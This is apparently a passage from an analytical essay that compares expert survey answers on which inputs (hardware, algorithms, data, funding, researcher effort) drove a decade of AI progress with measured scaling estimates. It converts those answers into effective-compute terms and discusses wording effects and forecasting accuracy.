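In the preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that the relatively even answers conflict with the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. The journal version omits this remark and moves the results on inputs to an appendix, but it keeps the warning about answers of 0% and 100%.

The remark was a fair first reading of the results, but the 2022 answers don't suggest that respondents thought cheap computing explained nearly everything. If they had, they should have given low answers for the other inputs, and the medians for training data and algorithms were only 10 points below the median for hardware.

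There are three reasons to doubt it as evidence about what drives progress. First, misunderstandings make the answers look more even, as in the example above. Second, the questions imagine cuts of different sizes, by a factor of four for computing power per dollar but only two for funding. A halving in the hardware question would presumably have lowered its median, which would strengthen the remark. Third, the inputs depend on each other. Better algorithms may have been useful only because computing was cheap enough to run them, and a respondent who believed this would give high answers for both.

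The remark also concerns cheap computing rather than computing in general. A respondent could think that hardware prices mattered only moderately and still believe that training compute was by far the most important input, because labs could have bought more chips even at higher prices. None of the five questions was directly about what would have happened if developers had trained their models with half as much compute.

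### How much the wording matters

The rest of the survey shows how strongly wording can affect such answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, even though the two events seem nearly the same.

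A smaller change in format also had a large effect. The forecast was 17 years from respondents who gave the number of years until the first event had a 50% chance of happening, and 34 years from those who gave its probability by certain dates. Grace and colleagues treat such differences as evidence that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide.

They also cite an extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples.

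The examples in the 2016 questions could have influenced answers in a similar way, but don't seem to have determined them. For algorithms, the only example was 20%, and the median answer was 50%. For researcher effort, the examples were 50% and 20%, and the median was 30%.

AI Impacts used two formats for its questions about timing and tested new wording for two other questions in 2023. It used only one version of each question about inputs, so the size of any wording effect on those answers is unknown. A survey could test for one by asking one random group about hardware prices, a second about training compute, and a third how many months later today's AI systems would have arrived. If the answers implied very different sensitivities, none of them would deserve much weight.

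### Research effort and an intelligence explosion

Another ESPAI question bears on how much research effort matters. Respondents judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

| Judgment | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
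| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

In every round, just over half of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better of being correct. This may seem to conflict with the low median for researcher effort, since a field that would lose only 25% of its progress if it lost half its researchers doesn't depend on them very strongly.

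The two answers are compatible if AI adds enough research effort. A 25% loss from halving effort means that progress is proportional to effort raised to the power 0.415, because 0.5^0.415 is 0.75. If the same relationship holds for increases, making progress ten times faster takes about 260 times as much research effort. With the 2016 median loss of 30%, it takes about 90 times as much. Running many copies of AI systems could conceivably supply that much effort, but the calculation extrapolates far beyond the halving that respondents were asked about. It also assumes that AI research and technological progress in general respond equally to effort.

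In 2023, 60% of the researchers said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first, and 17% said it had been slower. In 2016, the figures were 67% and 10%. These answers rest on direct experience, so they are probably more reliable than answers about a hypothetical past. But they don't show which input caused the acceleration, because compute, data, funding and the number of researchers were all growing.

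### What forecasts can add

There is no direct way to check the survey answers about inputs, because nobody can rerun the past decade with half as many researchers. But comparing forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how well experts understand AI progress.

Many experts appear to have expected slower AI progress than has occurred so far. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. The institute notes that scores on later sets of problems could be lower, but concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

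ESPAI respondents have also revised their views quickly. The date by which they gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For 15 of 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, however, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates.

A forecast of AI progress combines a belief about how fast the inputs will grow with a belief about how much they matter, so a forecast that turns out too low doesn't show that the forecaster underestimated the importance of compute or any other input. At the earlier estimate of 9.2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per tenfold increase in compute, compute growth of 5× a year adds 6.4 points a year. A forecaster who accepted that estimate but expected compute to grow only 2× a year would predict 2.8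 points. A forecaster who correctly expected 5× growth but thought a tenfold increase adds only 4 points would also predict 2.8. Both forecasts would be too low by the same amount, but only the second forecaster would have underestimated the effect of compute.

Conditional forecasts can separate the two beliefs, because forecasters are told how an input changes and predict only the result. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of this kind (METR, 2025). The participants were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions related to the automation of AI research.

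This is close to the reverse of the ESPAI question on researcher effort, since automation would add research labor instead of removing it. It also concerns the future, so some of the predictions could be tested if the conditions come about. The study had only 18 participants, so it is better suited to finding where forecasters disagree, which was one of its aims, than to estimating what experts in general believe.

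## Survey answers and measured sensitivities on one scale

The survey answers are percentages of "progress", while the measurements are changes in loss, benchmark scores or compute. Effective compute is the best common unit because it combines training compute with the gains from better algorithms and data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as the main input to AI development, on the grounds that few other factors predict progress as well as it does.

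METR used this unit in its 2025 pilot study of forecasters. It defined the scale-up between two models as how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using algorithms from the older model's time, if it had about three months to adapt to the larger compute budget.

No published study appears to convert the ESPAI answers to effective compute. The conversions below are original calculations that combine estimates from different studies, so they are rough.

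### Converting the five questions

If progress means growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, then:

reduction in progress = orders of magnitude lost / orders of magnitude gained over the decade

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 7 orders of magnitude of growth over roughly a decade to training compute and more than 4 to algorithms. The algorithms figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate, which is 4.3 orders, so the total is 11.3. Ho and colleagues paired their estimate with a million-fold rise in compute since 2014, which is 6 orders. Using 6 instead of 7 would lower the total to 10.3 and raise most of the percentages below by about a tenth.

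*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is 4.1 orders of magnitude per decade, which supports the figure of 4.3.

**Hardware.** For a lab with a fixed budget, a 20-fold fall in costs adds log₁₀ 20 = 1.30 orders of magnitude of compute, and a 5-fold fall adds 0.70. The difference is 0.60 orders of magnitude, and 0.60/11.3 is 5%.

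**Algorithms.** Half of 4.3 orders is about 2.2, or 19% of the total.

**Funding.** Halving the budget in every year halves training compute, which removes 0.30 orders of magnitude, or 3%. It also halves the staff and the number of experiments. If r, the returns to research effort, is 1, this halves algorithmic efficiency as well, and the total loss is 0.60 orders of magnitude, or 5%.

**Researcher effort.** With r = 1, halving researcher effort removes 0.30 orders of magnitude, or 3%. Cunningham and colleagues also set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. If r is 2, the loss is 5%. Reaching the survey's 25% would require an r above 9, which is higher than the upper ends of the intervals given earlier.

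**Training data.** The question can be read in at least two ways. One reading is half as many tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving Chinchilla's tokens raises its loss as much as cutting its compute by a factor of 2.1 with the best split between parameters and tokens, which is 0.32 orders of magnitude, or 3%.

If the question is about half as much growth in datasets, the effect is much larger. Suppose datasets grew with the square root of compute, or by 3.5 orders of magnitude over the decade. Half that growth would leave Chinchilla with 56 times fewer tokens, which would raise its loss as much as removing 2.3 orders of compute, or 21% of the total. A lab could offset much of this by repeating its text. By the repetition formula, 56 passes over the smaller dataset would reduce the effect to that of removing 0.6 orders of compute, although so many passes could cause overfitting.

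The question also mentions lower-quality datasets. Based on their experiment, Patel and Han attributed about two thirds of recent efficiency gains to better data. If that share holds for the whole 4.3 orders of magnitude, halving the improvement in data quality removes another 1.4 orders, or 13%.

| Change | Orders lost, out of 11.3 | Less progress | Delay | 2022 survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
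| Hardware costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 0.60 | 5% | 6 months | 60% |
| Half the training tokens | 0.32 | 3% | 3 months | 50% |
| Half the growth in tokens | 2.3 | 21% | 2.1 years | 50% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 2.2 | 19% | 1.9 years | 50% |
| Half the funding, training compute only | 0.30 | 3% | 3 months | 35% |
| Half the funding, including research | 0.60 | 5% | 6 months | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 0.30 | 3% | 3 months | 25% |

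The delays are calculated by assuming that effective compute grew steadily, by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year. Losing 60% of a decade's progress would then be a six-year delay, so the AI systems of 2022 would have been no better than those of 2016. The measurements imply that more expensive hardware would have caused a delay of about six months.

An older estimate for a different period gives similar results. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold rise in compute and a 25-fold gain from algorithms. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would account for only a factor of 8 in the rise in compute. On a log scale, halving this hardware growth removes 7% of the total growth, and halving the algorithmic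 gain removes 10%.

### Other rates of algorithmic progress

The baseline of 4.3 orders of magnitude per decade, or 2.7× a year, could be too low or too high. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates only about 1.6× a year with data and model size fixed. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10× a year, though Ho is unsure whether progress was that fast before the recent growth in post-training. The highest estimate given earlier is the catch-up rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

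| Algorithmic progress per year | Hardware question | Half the algorithmic progress | Half of all growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| 2.7× (baseline) | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| 10× | 4% | 29% | 21% |
| 60× | 2% | 36% | 14% |

Assuming a faster rate of algorithmic progress brings the measured figure for algorithms closer to the survey's 50% but moves the figure for hardware further from the survey's 60%, so no rate can close both gaps. The true rate is also hard to estimate. When Ho and colleagues directly compared models that had used similar amounts of compute, their estimates of the yearly improvement ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on their capability scale.

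The table treats compute and algorithms as independent. But if the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the earlier estimate implies that each order of magnitude of compute brings another 0.39 orders of magnitude of efficiency. Halving all growth in compute would then remove 3.5 orders of magnitude directly and about 1.4 more through lost efficiency, together 43% of the total.

The loss could reach 48% if scale-dependent changes account for 88% of algorithmic gains, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, and if those gains shrink in proportion to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a similar range of 45% to 50%.

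Halving all growth in compute could therefore reduce progress by nearly half, which is not far from the survey's 60%. But the scenario in the hardware question removes only 0.6 of the 7 orders of magnitude, and accounting for scale-dependence raises its effect only from 5% to 7%.

### Whether the answers fit together

If the inputs' effects add up on a log scale, halving the growth of all of them removes half of the progress, so the losses from halving each one separately must add up to 50%. The 2022 medians for hardware, training data and algorithms add up to 160%. Funding and researcher effort don't belong in this sum because they act through the other inputs.

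The gap is too large to be explained by medians not summing the way means do, or by different people answering different questions. At least half of the respondents to each question answered at or above the median, so each mean is at least half the corresponding median. The three means must therefore add up to at least 80%, so respondents as a group can't have been using an additive log scale.

Two other simple models allow larger answers. Progress could be proportional to the product of the inputs' growth, or the slowest-growing input could limit the rate of progress.

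| Model, with three equally important inputs | Loss from halving one input's growth | Loss from halving all three |
|---|---|---|
| Sum on a log scale | 17% | 50% |
| Product | 50% | 88% |
| Bottleneck | 50% | 50% |

The medians for training data and algorithms match the product and bottleneck models exactly, but the 60% for hardware matches neither. For halving an input's growth to cut progress by 60%, progress would have to be proportional to that growth raised to the power 1.32, so doubling the growth would multiply progress by 2.5.

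This could happen if most of the progress came late in the growth of compute, for example because neural networks were not very useful below some threshold. But benchmark evidence suggests that progress was not concentrated late. Cunningham and colleagues note that capabilities have risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude.

An earlier survey suggests that many experts think something other than compute would limit progress if compute were plentiful. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants said that unlimited computing resources would raise the rate of progress by at least 100%, so nearly half expected less than a doubling. But if a fourfold loss of computing power per dollar removes 60% of progress, a simple power law implies that a fourfold gain would multiply progress by 2.5. Both views can be right if a shortage of compute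 slows research but extra compute soon stops helping because something else, such as ideas, becomes the limit.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey question that could help distinguish these models. It would ask research managers how much progress they would make, relative to now, with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If researchers and compute have exponents of 0.33 and 0.67, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, the answers should be 1.26, 1.59 and 2 times as much. With a strict bottleneck, they should be 1, 1 and 2 times as much.

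### Misread questions and round numbers

Some respondents probably misread the questions, as Grace and colleagues suspected. But giving the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost can't explain much of the gap. If respondents otherwise agreed with the measurements, the answers for hardware would cluster near 5% and 95%, and the median would be near one of those values unless the two groups were almost equal in size. The mistake should also be about equally common for every input, yet the medians range from 25% to 60%.

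A better explanation may be that respondents confused halving an input's level with halving its growth. If hardware became 20 times cheaper, growth in spending accounts for about 5.7 of the 7 orders of magnitude of growth in compute. Halving that spending growth removes 25% of progress, or 35% with scale-dependence. Halving the growth of research effort eventually halves algorithmic progress, which removes 19%. The survey medians are 35% for funding and 25% for researcher effort, so this confusion could explain nearly all of the gap for both.

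The wording gives this idea some support, since only the hardware question, of the five on AI Impacts' page, mentions a log scale. But respondents would have had to overlook the examples in the funding and researcher questions, which clearly describe half the level. The confusion also can't explain the answers on algorithms, because that question is already about half the growth.

Respondents may instead have judged how much a staff cut would slow research at first. In the chess data, where λ is 0.39, halving effort immediately slows progress by 24%, almost exactly the survey's median for researchers. The lasting loss is smaller because the rate of progress recovers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when compute grows at its past rate, algorithmic progress closes half the gap to its new steady rate within months. A researcher who has seen a team lose half its members would know the initial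 slowdown well but might never have observed the recovery.

The simplest explanation for the 50% medians, especially the one for algorithms, is still that respondents tend to pick round numbers. Ordinary errors of judgment can also be as large as most of these gaps. METR (2026) warns that people's answers to counterfactual questions about AI and productivity may be inaccurate. In its early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. They were judging their own recent work, which should be easier than judging a decade of other people's work.

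The survey median for algorithms is well above the measured 19%, and research on how experts judge fast growth doesn't explain why. Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the measured pace of algorithmic progress surprisingly fast, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated progress in coding. But someone who underestimates the pace of algorithmic progress would be expected to give it too little credit on a log scale.

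### What counts as progress

Survey respondents could use their own idea of progress, and few people think of progress as the logarithm of effective compute. They may have imagined how useful AI systems would be, which is closer to METR's time horizon, a measure of task length.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.454. At that value, a quarter of the compute makes the time horizon 47% shorter, since 0.25^0.454 is 0.53. If the compute for experiments is also cut to a quarter, the time horizon is eventually 71% shorter. The table applies the same formula to the other questions.

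| Change | Less growth in log effective compute | Shorter time horizon | 2022 survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 5% | 47% to 71% | 60% |
| Half the funding | 3% to 5% | 27% to 46% | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 1% to 3% | 10% to 27% | 25% |
| Half the training tokens | 3% | 28% | 50% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 19% | 90% | 50% |

The lower figures for researcher effort use returns to staff of 0.32, and the higher ones use 1. In this unit, three of the five survey medians, including the one for hardware, fall within the measured range. Much of the apparent disagreement between the survey answers and the measurements could therefore come from the choice of unit. For example, when the time horizon doubles every seven months, losing half a year's progress is equivalent to roughly halving the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

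The match is partly luck. The exponent of 0.454 comes from two families of language models released after the 2022 survey, and METR had not yet introduced the time horizon when respondents answered. The medians for algorithms and data also don't fit. A respondent who consistently thought in terms of task length should have said that AI progress would have been about 90% lower with half the algorithmic progress. Respondents most likely thought roughly in levels of usefulness for some questions and fell back on proportions for others.

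### Knock-on effects of cheap hardware

The 5% figure for hardware assumes that labs would have spent the same amount on compute and improved their algorithms as quickly. If hardware had been more expensive, labs would also have run fewer experiments and gained less from scale-dependent methods. Adding both effects raises the loss to about 1.0 orders of magnitude, or 9%, a delay of about 10 months.

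Investment could matter far more than cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, while chip performance per dollar has risen only about 1.5× a year. But if companies invested because cheap hardware had made early successes possible, hardware prices also explain some of that spending.

Reaching 60%, or 6.8 orders, would take a very large effect of this kind. With the effects on experiments and scale included, each order of compute lost removes about 1.6 orders of effective compute. Labs would then need to lose 4.2 orders of compute, and higher hardware prices account for only 0.6. The other 3.6 would have to come from labs spending about 4,000 times less on training by the end of the decade.

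That is nearly two thirds of the decade's growth in spending on a log scale. Someone who believes the deep learning boom could hardly have started without cheap graphics chips might accept this. But higher prices could also increase spending, because a lab might raise its budget to compensate.

No one has measured which response is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in their model in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies, but note that investors fund most of the companies' budgets based on expectations rather than current revenue. They would like AI companies to help estimate how strongly better capabilities attract more investment, among other figures.

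AI systems now also speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents launched. Combined with their other figures, this implies that losing some compute would eventually reduce effective compute by 2.4 times the direct loss, because weaker models would also contribute less to research. The hardware effect would then rise from 5% to about 13%. This feedback can't explain the 2022 answers, because AI contributed little to research during the decade that respondents were judging, but it could justify a higher answer today.

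### Fields other than language models

The measurements mostly concern language models, where spending grew unusually fast. But the survey respondents had published on all kinds of machine learning, and the questions were about AI in general. In a field where budgets grew slowly, cheaper hardware made up a larger share of the growth in effective compute.

Optimization software is an extreme example. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of software from around 2001 and 2020 for linear and mixed-integer programming, two standard types of planning problem. Hardware became 20 times faster, as in the survey question. Algorithms became 9 times faster for linear problems and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. If hardware had become only 5 times faster, progress on a log scale would have been 27% lower for linear problems and 20% lower for mixed-integer ones.

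Image recognition falls in between, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithms and compute contributed about equally to progress. A respondent from that field would have good reason to rate algorithms higher than the language-model figures suggest.

These fields help explain why hardware and algorithms both received high answers, but they can't explain all of the hardware result. Even if hardware prices alone had driven progress, the survey's change would have removed only 46% of that progress on a log scale.

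### Interactions that the measurements miss

Scaling experiments hold the other inputs fixed, but historically the inputs affected each other. This matters most for the question on algorithms. The conversion assumes compute would have grown by 7 orders of magnitude even with half as many new ideas, but labs may have scaled up because transformers made it worthwhile. If half the algorithmic progress had also meant half the growth in compute, AI would have lost 50% of its progress, which is the survey median.

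Language-model compute grew fastest in the 2012–2023 data shortly after the transformer appeared, which gives this explanation some support. It is unknown how much less labs would have spent without the transformer. Still, this is the only explanation besides round numbers that can account for most of the gap for algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data, and the compute used for training, experiments and running AI researchers as possible bottlenecks. If one of these had been scarce, cutting it would have slowed progress more than its average contribution suggests. The scaling experiments give some evidence that moderate cuts in data would not have this effect, because a lab can use a larger model or repeat its text. The evidence is weaker for researchers and experiment compute, where estimates of how easily one can replace the other range from almost not at all to very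 easily.

### Where they agree

Researcher effort has the lowest median in the 2022 survey and one of the smallest measured effects. Funding has the second-lowest median and also a small measured effect. The survey and the measurements therefore both suggest that halving these inputs would have reduced the decade's progress by far less than half.

Hardware ranks first in the survey, but which measured effect it should be compared with depends on how respondents interpreted the question. If they took it literally, the measured effect of hardware is well below that of algorithms. If they were judging all growth in compute, the measured effect is 31% to 48%, ahead of 21% for growth in datasets and 19% for algorithms, and the measured order is close to the survey's.

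Ho and colleagues found the same order when they broke down the improvement in language models from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3. Larger models accounted for 49%, larger datasets for 32%, and better algorithms and data quality for 19%. This also fits the 2023 survey, where respondents rated hardware highest and algorithms near the bottom.

Agreement on how the inputs rank is weaker than agreement that they all mattered. At 10× a year, algorithmic progress would rank ahead of compute, with 29% for halving its growth against 21% for halving compute growth. Scale-dependence could put compute back ahead.

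Experts may also come closer to the measurements when they use the same units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, which is within the range of the statistical estimates. At that rate, halving algorithmic progress over a decade would remove 23% of the growth in effective compute, less than half the survey median. But Amodei runs an AI company and may have known the published estimates, so his single guess is not an independent check on them.
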